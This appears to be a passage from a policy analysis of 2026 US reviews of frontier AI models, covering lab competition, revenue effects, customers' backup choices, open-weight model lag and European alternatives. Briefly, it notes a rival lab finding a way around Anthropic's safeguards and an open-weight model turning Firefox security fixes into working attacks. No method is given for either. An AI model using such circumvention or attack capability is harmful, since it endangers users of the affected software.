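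The United States wants its allies to act on its warnings about Chinese suppliers, but it often can't share all the intelligence behind them, so allies have to take the warnings partly on trust. That will be harder if the Pentagon gives an American lab the same label as those suppliers over a contract clause while another American agency uses the lab's best model.

The broad definition could also count against American companies. Under the appeals court's reading, a supplier is a risk if it can stop a product from working, whatever its motives. As the June 2026 order showed, a European ministry that used the same test would have to treat every American lab that serves it from American servers as a risk. A copy of Qwen on the ministry's own computers would pose less of this risk than Claude or GPT. The ministry would still have good reasons to avoid Qwen, but it would have to base them on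 a finding about Chinese control.

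## How the schemes change competition between labs

Access schemes can determine when a lab may sell its newest model to anyone, so they can affect its sales more than losing one government customer would. In the summer of 2026, decisions under these schemes delayed the public release of OpenAI's flagship model by 13 days and took Anthropic's off the market for 18. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June. Critics most often warn that the schemes will entrench the largest labs, but the sales figures so far don't settle whether they will.

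### What 44 days cost a lab

Suppose a lab has a new flagship model ready every 120 days. Officials review each model for 30 days, and then only trusted partners can use it for the next 14 days. The public gets the model 44 days after it was ready, when 37 percent of the 120 days until the next model have passed.

The next model is also 44 days late, so each one still spends 120 days as the lab's newest product on general sale. The lab therefore doesn't lose 37 percent of its selling time. But each model is older when it reaches the public, and how much that hurts the lab depends on the competition.

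The first lab might have one rival that also finishes a new model every 120 days, halfway between the first lab's models. If each new model is slightly better than the one before, whoever made it, then without any review the two labs would take turns having the best model, for 60 days each.

| What happens | Days from ready to public release | Days out of 120 when the first lab has the best public model |
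|---|---|---|
| Officials review nobody | 0 | 60 |
| Officials review only the first lab, one stage after another | 44 | 16 |
| Officials review only the first lab, during tests it would run anyway | 14 | 46 |
| Officials review both labs, one stage after another | 44 | 60 |
| Nobody faces review, but an order takes the first lab's model off sale for 18 days, three days after launch | 0 | 42 |

A lab that faces the full process alone loses almost three quarters of its lead. If both labs face it, neither loses ground to the other, but the public waits 44 days longer for each of their models. A developer outside the scheme gains on both, because if it is 90 days behind them, it would appear to customers to be only 46 days behind.

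Running the review alongside the lab's own tests removes 30 of the 44 days. OpenAI nearly did this with GPT-5.6, because officials had started examining the model well before the partner preview. Most of the delay that customers noticed came from the preview.

The 18 days in the last row come from the June order, which did not apply to Anthropic's rivals. In the example, the lab loses 30 percent of its lead over those days, and it would lose more if a review had already delayed the launch. A model that launched on day 44 and went offline on day 47 would return on day 65, five days after the rival released a better one.

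Real release cycles can be shorter than 120 days. Anthropic released versions of Mythos on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November, gaps of 84 and 69 days. A delay of 44 days would be 52 percent of the first gap and 64 percent of the second. However, the longest review the executive order describes is 30 days, and a lab can agree on a shorter one.

The best reply to these calculations is that many customers don't buy the best model. Hammond (2026) reported in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Fable 5 had levelled off at about 11 percent of American companies' spending on Anthropic's tools. Miles Clements, a partner at the investment firm Accel, which has put nearly $1 billion into Anthropic, told Hammond that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier". If so, a lab whose flagship is late loses prestige and some of its most demanding customers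 but keeps most of its revenue.

OpenAI's results fit this view, as the thirteen-day delay before GPT-5.6's public release did the company no visible lasting harm. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 reached the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But by late August OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35 percent since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, and people who knew the figures attributed much of the growth to GPT-5.6.

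### What the June shutdown did to Anthropic's sales

Anthropic was in a harder position because it lost a model it was already selling. It could still sell its older Claude models, which limited the damage.

Hammond reported that its revenue growth "took a hit" in June, largely because of the government's decision, and has since rebounded. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. The most optimistic investors had expected more than $80 billion in July, but the 18 days in June don't account for the whole gap, since Fable also sold more slowly than earlier flagships after it came back.

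OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models through one account, so they can switch in minutes. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on the site yage.ai, found that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June, while OpenAI's rose from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. The post concludes that Anthropic lost share mainly to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June that helped raise its maker's share from zero to 6.7 percent.

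The post's own figures weaken that conclusion. MiniMax, a Chinese developer not subject to any order, lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks, more than Anthropic lost. Google, DeepSeek and Tencent also lost share. A popular new model seems to have taken traffic from nearly everyone. Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable came out. Developers on OpenRouter probably dropped some of the extra use that Fable had brought and kept the rest on Claude.

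Card payments moved much more. In June, OpenAI received 49.9 percent of spending on AI platforms by customers of Slash, a company that issues payment cards to businesses, and Anthropic received 47.6 percent. In July, Anthropic received 67.9 percent and OpenAI 30.0 percent, according to Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026). Slash gives no shares for May, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's July gain reversed a fall in June. Large single bills also distort the sample. One customer accounted for about 80 percent of July spending on Runway, one of the smaller platforms.

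Slash also found that, among software companies and start-ups with meaningful spending on either lab, the share using both fell from 26.8 percent in June to 15.4 percent in July. Some may have taken on a second supplier while Fable was unavailable and then dropped it, but the change could also be monthly noise.

The steadiest data come from Ramp, which manages companies' expenses and counts how many of them pay each lab. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5 percent of businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June, and 39.7 percent paid OpenAI, up 0.23 points. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts Anthropic at 43.8 percent in August. Bratton's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* reports that Anthropic's most popular product, the programming tool Claude Code, also kept its lead over rivals. If companies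 did leave Anthropic because of the shutdown, more started paying it than left.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, blames Fable's weak sales on its price, which is about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysts and investors told Hammond in August that price and performance mattered more to customers than political uncertainty did. Anthropic's growth then slowed to about 45 percent over the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, problems with Fable's data retention and a strong new model from OpenAI.

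Anthropic's warnings are broader than these results. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February ban on federal use and the Pentagon's designation. It also warned that measures like the June order could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports a further warning that the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts. These passages are poor evidence that customers have left, because a prospectus is supposed to list what could go wrong and a company may be sued for leaving something out. OpenAI's warnings can't be compared with Anthropic's because it filed for its own listing confidentially,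 as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports.

Investors had reason to worry about the timing of Anthropic's share offering as well as its sales. During the shutdown, the forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88 to about 78 percent. FutureSearch expected regulators to ask more questions about a company whose main product the government could switch off. The Commerce Department lifted the order soon afterwards, and Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October.

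The order came at a fairly lucky time for Anthropic. The research firm Forrester judged that the direct loss was small because Fable had been on sale for only three days and few companies had built it into their systems. An order against a model that thousands of companies had relied on for six months would do far more damage. The same order would also hurt a smaller lab more. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, whereas a start-up with one model and a few months' cash might not survive an 18-day shutdown.

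### Early revenue and feedback from partners

A lab still earns money during a partner-only period, because partners pay for the model. They also find faults and suggest improvements before the public can use it, and they start building their own systems around it. This favours labs that already have the kind of customers officials trust. A new lab that has never sold to a bank or a power company has few potential partners to propose.

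Even a short list of trusted partners can be worth a lot to a lab if they use AI heavily. In July the top 1 percent of businesses in Ramp's data spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, while the median business spent $11.95. Twenty heavy users could therefore bring in much more than twenty typical customers, but they would still be a small part of the market. Anthropic alone has 6,000 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year with it, according to figures it gave investors.

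Labs gave favoured customers early access long before any official asked them to, so a scheme adds only the government's say over who gets it. Sam Altman objected to that part when GPT-5.6 went to its first partners. He wrote that a required preview period for extra testing "is not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted by SmarterX, an AI education company.

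Neither OpenAI nor the government has published what the GPT-5.6 partners spent in those 13 days or which faults they found. Early partners could plausibly give a lab a lasting advantage, but no one has measured the effect.

### Fixed costs of facilities and staff

A high-security review like the one in the August framework requires a lab to deliver the model safely, spare engineers to answer questions, and probably employ people with security clearances. Most of this costs the same however many customers the lab has.

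Nobody has published what each review costs a lab. If it were $5 million, a figure invented for illustration, Anthropic would take in that amount in about 40 minutes at its July revenue. A lab with yearly revenue of $50 million would spend a tenth of it on a single review.

But the second lab would probably never face a review. A company that can afford to train a model advanced enough for review can usually afford the $5 million cost too. I expect the cost to matter mostly for a well-funded newcomer whose first closed model turns out better than expected, because established labs will already have staff and procedures for reviews.

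The framework's limit on employees' access to a model under review may hurt the leading labs more. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research. A competitor below the threshold could keep using its own best model during a review.

### Knowing rules that others can't read

Companies that have seen the framework can finish a model's safeguards in the order officials will examine them, book the right staff and tell customers the release date in advance, while other companies have to guess what the framework contains.

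Reports differ on how many companies saw the framework on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the White House meeting alongside the largest developers. SmarterX, relying on The New York Times, put the total at roughly a dozen companies. A month later, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies were "generally" left out of the administration's conversations.

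These accounts can all be true if a few small companies got in and most did not, but none of them names the small companies. An earlier exception was Reflection AI, a much smaller lab that works on open models, which was at a White House briefing in May about the planned order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Meta and Nvidia, which both attended in August, are not small, but they have also published open-weight models, so some of those present knew that side of the industry. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, complained that outsiders have "no visibility" into who is helping to shape the framework.

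On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The group included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some passages for security, but wrote that sharing the framework only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure", help those companies capture their regulator, and entrench their models.

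The complaint is more credible because the signatories have no stake in an AI lab's sales that would explain such an unusual alliance. However, they give no example of a lab that has lost a customer or delayed a product because of the secrecy, so they are right to say only "may".

The framework's exemption for open-weight models and models below the state of the art isn't settled. If it were, there would be a good objection to the letter, because small labs wouldn't need to read the framework. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on the day of the August meeting, officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. An open-weight lab planning next year's model therefore can't tell whether it will need a review, and it would have less time to prepare if it heard about the change only after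 the large labs did. A company that wasn't briefed also faces what Semafor called a "complicated choice" about whether to opt in, because it has to decide whether to join a process it can't read about.

Research on medical devices gives some reason to think that publishing review criteria matters. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, a 2017 study of American approvals, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to bring out a new type of high-risk device waited about seven months, or 34 percent, longer for approval than the companies that followed. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Waits became noticeably shorter once the regulator had published objective guidelines. Small firms were also less likely to go first. The effect should be smaller for AI, because a voluntary 30-day review of a model is a much lighter burden than a device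 approval. But a newcomer to AI review also doesn't know what the reviewers want.

### Government approval as a selling point

A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one that American security agencies have examined, as some open-weight companies told Nolan they feared. A salesperson can easily present the review as a certificate of quality, though it isn't meant as one.

Evidence from ordinary procurement supports part of the idea. *Procuring Firm Growth* (Ferraz, Finan and Szerman, 2015) compared Brazilian firms that narrowly won government contracts with firms that narrowly lost. Winners grew faster and kept their gains after the contracts ended, partly because they entered other markets. A contract brings money as well as reputation, so the study can't show how much approval alone helps a firm.

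Government approval doesn't seem to matter greatly to private buyers, since Anthropic gained on OpenAI even after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April, a month after the declaration, 34.4 percent of businesses in Ramp's data paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3 percent paid for OpenAI's. It was the first time Anthropic had led. Most of those businesses don't sell to the military, and they apparently cared more about the product than about the government's view of the company. Some may have taken the dispute as a sign of how good Claude was.

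Government disapproval had a clear and strong effect on defence sales, where the government is the customer, but an effect is hard to find in the wider market. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). Banks and hospitals fall somewhere in between because their regulators also have views on suppliers, but there are no separate figures for them.

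### Bargaining with one lab at a time

A government has more power over a lab that negotiates alone. If officials delay one lab, it loses sales to the others every day it holds out, and the others have no reason to help it. The first two rows of the table above are 44 days apart for the lab concerned, which gives its rival 44 extra days to win customers.

Both leading labs made concessions in the summer. Anthropic made a list of promises to get Fable back, and OpenAI made "many changes" during what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth" with officials before GPT-5.6 came out, according to Fortune (2026). Some of these changes may have made the model safer, but outsiders can't tell which because neither OpenAI nor the officials have listed them.

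Kharazian also told Hammond that data retention rules imposed by the Trump administration had held back Fable's sales. Such rules set how long a lab keeps records of what its customers ask, which can deter customers that handle confidential material, such as law firms and hospitals. If his account is right, Anthropic sells its flagship under a condition that may not apply to its rivals' flagships, and this could handicap Anthropic for longer than the 18-day shutdown did.

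A lab that wants to list its shares is especially vulnerable to government pressure. Fortune pointed out in July that Anthropic, which had just started the listing process and was racing OpenAI to go public, had reasons to appease the administration well beyond its federal contracts. Senate Democrats objected to the administration's approach as "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Unpredictability gives the administration bargaining power, because a lab that can't tell what will trigger an order has to keep officials happy in general.

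Officials would reply that they bargained with each lab separately because each model was different, and that they had no finished framework in June. That is a fair excuse for how they acted in June, but they have had a common text since August. They could publish the start and end dates of each review to show that the text has made treatment more even.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

The fullest argument that individual bargaining distorts the market is *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which Louise Marie Hurel wrote just after the G7 summit for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. She predicted three consequences of treating access to AI as a matter of national security.

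She expected each lab and each government to set its own levels of access, with no common standard. This has largely happened. Within four weeks Anthropic got a binding order, OpenAI got a request, and each ended up with its own terms. The August framework may have reduced the differences between American reviews, but nobody outside can check. She also asked whether the order's 30 days are the minimum that a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". Officials still haven't answered, and for a lab on a 120-day cycle, 30 days is a quarter of the cycle.

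Exclusion has been narrower than Hurel feared when she wrote that people in every country other than the United States would be left out. Fable returned to customers worldwide two weeks later, and OpenAI kept offering its cyber models to European defenders, though foreign organisations did wait longer for Mythos. Hurel also expected excluded countries to turn to open-weight models, which concerns customers more than labs. She paid less attention to exclusion inside the United States, where small labs have complained the most.

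Her main worry in RUSI's analysis is that governments will capture the labs and shape what they sell, since a company that has just been declared a supply-chain risk "has little leverage to refuse". The 28 groups have the opposite fear, that large labs will shape the government's rules to suit themselves.

There was more evidence for the second kind over the summer, when Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted terms they did not want. The best evidence for the first kind is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before others saw it. Commenting on a draft is normal in rule-making, but it is unusual that their competitors couldn't do the same. Without the text, we cannot tell whether the three labs got anything for themselves.

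The two kinds can also reinforce each other. Officials may be more willing to listen to a lab's views on a rival if the lab has given them what they want. Hurel notes that giving the government early access can act as a "moat" that protects a lab from competitors, and can help it win contracts. Anthropic's record fits that theory poorly, because neither two years of sharing models with government testers nor a clearance for secret work prevented the order or the Pentagon's ban.

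### When a rival reports a flaw

The order against Fable began with a finding by Amazon, which also develops AI models. The case showed other companies that if they find a way around a competitor's safeguards, they can report it to the government instead of to the competitor, and perhaps get the product taken off the market.

There is no evidence that Amazon meant to harm Anthropic, and as an investor and supplier it had a great deal to lose. A rival with no stake in Anthropic would not have to weigh such losses. In the example above, an 18-day order gives the other lab 18 extra days in the lead, in return for a few researchers' time.

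Officials have good reason to want labs to report flaws in competitors' models, because those labs employ some of the people best able to find dangerous ones. A rule against reporting would leave flaws in place to protect sales. The problem is how officials respond to the reports. In June they acted only against Anthropic, although Anthropic's tests suggested that other labs' models had the same weakness. If officials routinely ran a reported attack against every comparable model before acting, a lab would gain much less by reporting a weakness that its own model shared.

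The risk could also make labs more secretive. Safety improves when labs let partners attack their models and share what went wrong with other labs. A lab that saw Fable become unavailable three days after launch may give partners less freedom to test its models, or insist that they report only to the lab. One case can't show whether labs are responding this way.

### The case that review helps competition

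So far the drawbacks have been easier to see than the benefits, partly because no one sees a disaster that a review prevents. A serious attack carried out with one lab's model would probably hurt every lab, because frightened customers would hesitate to use any lab's models and lawmakers would be unlikely to restrict only the company at fault. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A careful lab therefore can't fully protect itself against a careless rival, and has good reason to want the rival's models reviewed.

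Competition makes it hard for a lab to be careful alone. In the example, a lab that takes 44 extra days by itself has the best public model for 16 of every 120 days instead of 60. If its rival also takes 44 extra days, the lab loses nothing to that rival. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would slow its progress only as part of an industry-wide effort. A shared review could let labs slow down together, which each might want to do but none can do alone without losing ground to its rivals.

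A common process would also be fairer than what happened in June, because OpenAI and Anthropic would both wait for about the same time and for known reasons. I think this is the strongest argument for the framework, but it depends on every leading lab taking part. The framework is voluntary, and the table shows how much a lab could gain by staying out while its rival went through the full process. The threat of an export order may keep every lab in, but then the scheme's fairness would depend on a power that the government has already used unevenly.

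Small labs may also gain from the review. A lab whose models fall below the threshold can release them the day they are ready, while the leaders wait up to 44 days in the example. This is evidence against the claim that the scheme entrenches large firms. Most likely, the review helps a small lab until it gets close to the frontier, then makes it harder to catch up, because the lab has to learn unpublished rules that its larger rivals already know.

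The exemption also helps foreign rivals. The risk-analysis firm RANE predicted in the summer that limits on American releases would slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning about looser rules elsewhere, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). Both are forecasts, and Anthropic has an interest in lighter rules. The exemption weakens the disaster argument too, because an attack carried out with an unreviewed open-weight model would frighten customers just as much.

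## What customers outside the schemes do instead

An access scheme reduces a lab's sales only if its customers have alternatives. A bank in Lyon that can't be sure of keeping access to an American model can accept the risk, keep a second supplier ready, run an open-weight model on its own computers, or pay for a model made in Europe.

### A rule for choosing

A customer should choose the restricted model if:

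value of the restricted model − (chance of a cut-off × cost of sudden loss) > value of the best alternative

"Value" means what a model is worth to the customer over a year, minus what the customer pays for it, so a cheap model can have a higher value than a more capable one. The cost of suddenly losing a model includes the work that stops and the rush to rebuild software around another.

Suppose the restricted model is worth 100 to a company, the best model that nobody can switch off is worth 85, and suddenly losing access to the restricted model would cost the company 100. The restricted model's advantage of 15 equals the expected loss from a 15 percent chance of a cut-off, so the company should choose the alternative if it thinks a cut-off is more likely than that.

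If the company has already tested a second model and can move to it within a day, the cost of a cut-off falls to 30. The break-even chance then rises to 50 percent, because half of 30 is 15, so the company can sensibly buy from a supplier that it expects to lose in one year out of three.

A backup isn't free, since someone has to keep testing it. If that costs 5 a year, the options compare like this:

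| Chance of a cut-off in the year | Restricted model alone | Restricted model with backup | Alternative alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 93.5 | 85 |
| 10% | 90 | 92 | 85 |
| 20% | 80 | 89 | 85 |
| 40% | 60 | 83 | 85 |

A backup is worth its cost once the company's chance of losing access to the American model reaches about 7 percent. From there up to 33 percent, the company's best option is to keep buying the American model and have the backup ready. Above 33 percent, the alternative is the better purchase.

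A government that bans Chinese models becomes more dependent on American ones, unless it has a good model of its own. If the best alternative a ministry can still use is worth only 70, the ministry should keep the American model until the chance of a cut-off passes 30 percent, even if it has no backup.

The backup also has to remain available when the customer loses access to the first model. In June 2026, OpenAI's models were an adequate backup for Claude because the order covered only Anthropic. If an order covered every American lab, only a model from another country or a copy of a model on the customer's own computers would help.

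### What the June order cost a prepared customer

Customers that could switch models lost little in the cut-off of June 2026. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable was gone for 18 days, about 5 percent of a year. If a year of Fable was worth 100 points to a customer and a year of an older model 85, a customer that switched the same evening lost about 0.7 points, plus the effort of switching. Even if it had expected the same cut-off every year, it would have done better to keep Fable than to use the older model all year.

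A customer would realistically lose 100 only if it couldn't switch or if the cut-off lasted much longer. A hospital that has trained its staff and built its records system around one model may come close.

The chance of another cut-off is the hardest term to estimate, because the United States has done this only once and one event can't give a reliable probability. Lutnick kept the power to cut off access again, but the first order led to weeks of negotiation for his department and a quarrel with allies. Customers abroad should probably worry as much about delay as about sudden loss. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer than American ones to get Mythos back, and a model is worth less when it arrives late, even if nobody ever cuts off access to it.

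### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general capability index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

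The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open model comes out. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that labs have built but not released. Customers can't buy those models, so the comparison is a good guide for them, though a poor guide to who is ahead technically.

*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists a similar average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so open models have kept pace but have not caught up.

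Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, the skill that the access schemes restrict. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored about where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies use different tests, so their results don't show that the gap widened between the summer and October.

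A bank that isn't a trusted partner can't get Mythos, though, so the relevant comparison is between GLM and Fable. Fable's classifiers block many requests to look for flaws. No outside company can block requests to an open-weight model that the bank runs on its own servers, so for finding flaws such a model may be more useful than the strongest American model the bank can buy.

Attackers can do the same. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

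Published benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, estimates that they lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag a customer would notice.

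The gap also depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds open models level with closed ones at building websites, but well behind on very long documents. On a test that requires finding several facts hidden in a text of about a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 percent. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, also admits that developers get open models into everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. A firm that sorts invoices might put an open model at 99 on the scale above, while a law firm with huge case files might put it at 60.

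### Who uses Chinese models, and since when

Choosing an open-weight model usually means choosing a Chinese one. Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, called Europe's open models "not impressive" in June and said that the Americans had moved to closed ones. He exaggerated a little, since Nvidia was still publishing weights, and Amazon did the same in December.

Large European companies had started to spread their risk before the order. A week after it, Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, according to Marchandon, in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Siemens was running DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen alongside American models. Renault had access to DeepSeek but hardly used it. Orange said that running a Chinese model in Europe sends no data back to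 China.

The British financial company Revolut went further and replaced its OpenAI and Anthropic coding assistants with GLM. Its head of AI infrastructure said about 2,000 engineers now use GLM by default, coding takes about 60 percent less time, and related AI costs have fallen by almost 90 percent. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported this in November. It has an interest in promoting the story, but the figures are Revolut's own. He is quoted on speed and cost, but not on the June order.

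Customers outside Europe and North America began moving to Chinese models earlier. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Qwen, having used models from Meta and Google for earlier versions. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Xinhua reports that the Chinese company ModelBest is helping to train a national model for Laos. For a country with little computing power of its own, adapting a free model is far cheaper than training one, regardless of US policy.

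#### Before and after 12 June

The best-known figures come from OpenRouter:

- In the first two weeks of June, Chinese models in the top 20 processed twice as many tokens as American ones, according to Traders Union, a financial website that relays another outlet's figures.
- In July, Chinese models had 46.4 percent of tokens and American models 35.7 percent, according to Forkast, a technology news site. That is 1.3 times as many.
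- In the week of 3 to 9 August, Chinese models had 34.25 trillion tokens and American models 9.17 trillion, or 3.7 times as many, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), from a state-owned Chinese newspaper.

The ratio went from 2 to 1.3 to 3.7 in two months, so it is not good evidence of anything. The three counts probably cover different sets of models. American traffic supposedly more than doubled in the August week, which would make sense if the count included only the highest-ranked models and a new one had just joined them.

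Forkast argues that companies turned to Chinese models to get around the American restrictions. But Chinese models were already ahead during a period that fell mostly before the order. The August jump also has a simpler explanation, since use of one new DeepSeek model rose by 302 percent in a week.

Customers turn to open models more because of price than out of fear. DeepSeek's flagship cost 87 cents per million output tokens, about a sixtieth of the price of Fable 5. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said that use of open models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Because of the price difference, token counts also overstate how much revenue American labs have lost. At those two prices, a Chinese lab that processed twice as many tokens as Anthropic would earn about a thirtieth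 of the revenue.

The cut-off therefore mostly coincided with a shift that was already happening. It probably made European companies take backups more seriously, since several said so within days. Showing a larger effect would require comparing foreign and American customers' spending on American models since Fable returned on 1 July. The order interrupted service for both groups, but foreign customers have had more reason to fear another order. If that fear mattered, their spending should have grown more slowly than American customers' spending. Nobody has published this comparison.

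### European, British and Canadian alternatives

Europe's plans for its own AI also predate the order. Earlier in June, the European Commission had presented its "tech sovereignty" package, which proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. It has also planned five sites for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* points out that these take years to build, while the political risk can change quickly.

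The Innovator, a business newsletter, reported that in the week after the order the luxury group LVMH said it would move its cloud service to the French provider Scaleway, and that a newspaper, an insurer and a large hospital made similar switches. Big companies rarely choose a new cloud provider in five days, so these decisions almost certainly predate the order. The switches also concern data storage and computing more than AI models.

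The French lab Mistral is the leading European alternative. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led its €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, and the French defence ministry announced an agreement to use its models in January 2026. Mistral lets customers run many of its models on their own servers and focuses on partnerships with European industry. This suits a manufacturer that needs a reliable model for a narrow job, but Mistral doesn't offer banks a model comparable to Mythos.

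European cloud services can also cost more. Capgemini's chief operating officer put the premium at up to 40 percent, according to Mukherjee and Marchandon in *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*.

Britain has put most of its money into computing power and start-ups. In 2025 it opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, and promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that supports British companies. It also aims to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The country's best-known lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. If Britain were cut off for a long time, its most likely fallback would be to run someone else's open-weight model on its own machines.

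Canada has Cohere, which sells models to businesses and public bodies that want to run them privately. The government committed C$2 billion to computing in 2024 and awarded Cohere up to C$240 million of it to spend on capacity in a Canadian data centre that CoreWeave, an American company, would build. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said at the G7 lunch that democracies should also produce "the second most capable AI", a position China now holds and Cohere would like to help fill.

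All of these projects use American chips. *'Making China the elephant in the room'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a Stanford estimate that the United States and China together have 90 percent of the world's computing power. A domestic model still reduces the risk, because Washington can't easily switch off chips that are already in a French data centre. It could refuse to sell replacements, but France would then have years, rather than an evening, to adapt.

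In late June, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic inside the bloc (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). A European office would not have helped much, because Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Anthropic would have needed American permission to move a controlled model's weights to Vienna. For the plan to work, the company would have had to leave the United States before officials objected, as they surely would have.

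Under the rule above, a single company rarely has reason to choose a domestic model that is both worse and more expensive than an open-weight one. A government has better reasons to pay for one, because doing so can protect every company in the country at once, keep skilled engineers at home, and strengthen the government's bargaining position with Washington. Macron described French funding as insurance in case cooperation between democracies breaks down, and such funding can be reasonable even if that cooperation holds.

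### Will anyone buy what may be switched off?

At Evian, Macron told the Americans that wider access was in their own interest. According to Stargardter, he argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be cut off at any moment. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government treated access like a light switch.

However, people are still buying. Anthropic's revenue was higher in July than before the cut-off. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, explains why many users still pay for the best closed models even as open ones improve. The price of a task collapses once an open model can do it, but by then closed models can do something more valuable that open ones can't. Buyers who need that will accept some risk. The allied governments privately asked Lutnick for access the same week they talked publicly about independence.

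Macron's "nobody" was therefore wrong, at least for 2026, but his argument works better as a claim about price and loyalty. A customer that fears a cut-off will pay less for the model, avoid long contracts and keep a rival's product ready. In Mozilla's survey, half of the developers already used both open and closed models. The argument is strongest for buyers who can't tolerate interruptions, such as power companies and defence ministries, and weakest for software teams that can change models in an afternoon.

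Closed models also remain popular among America's closest customers. Western Europe and South America were the only regions in Mozilla's survey where developers used closed models more than open ones. If Macron is right, that should start to change over the next few years, especially if open models stay within a few months of the leading models.

### Does using a choke point weaken it?

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone wants to connect where others already are. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012, for example, the EU and the United States got most Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT, the Belgian system that carries payment messages between banks. But each use of this power gives other countries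 a reason to build a way around the hub.

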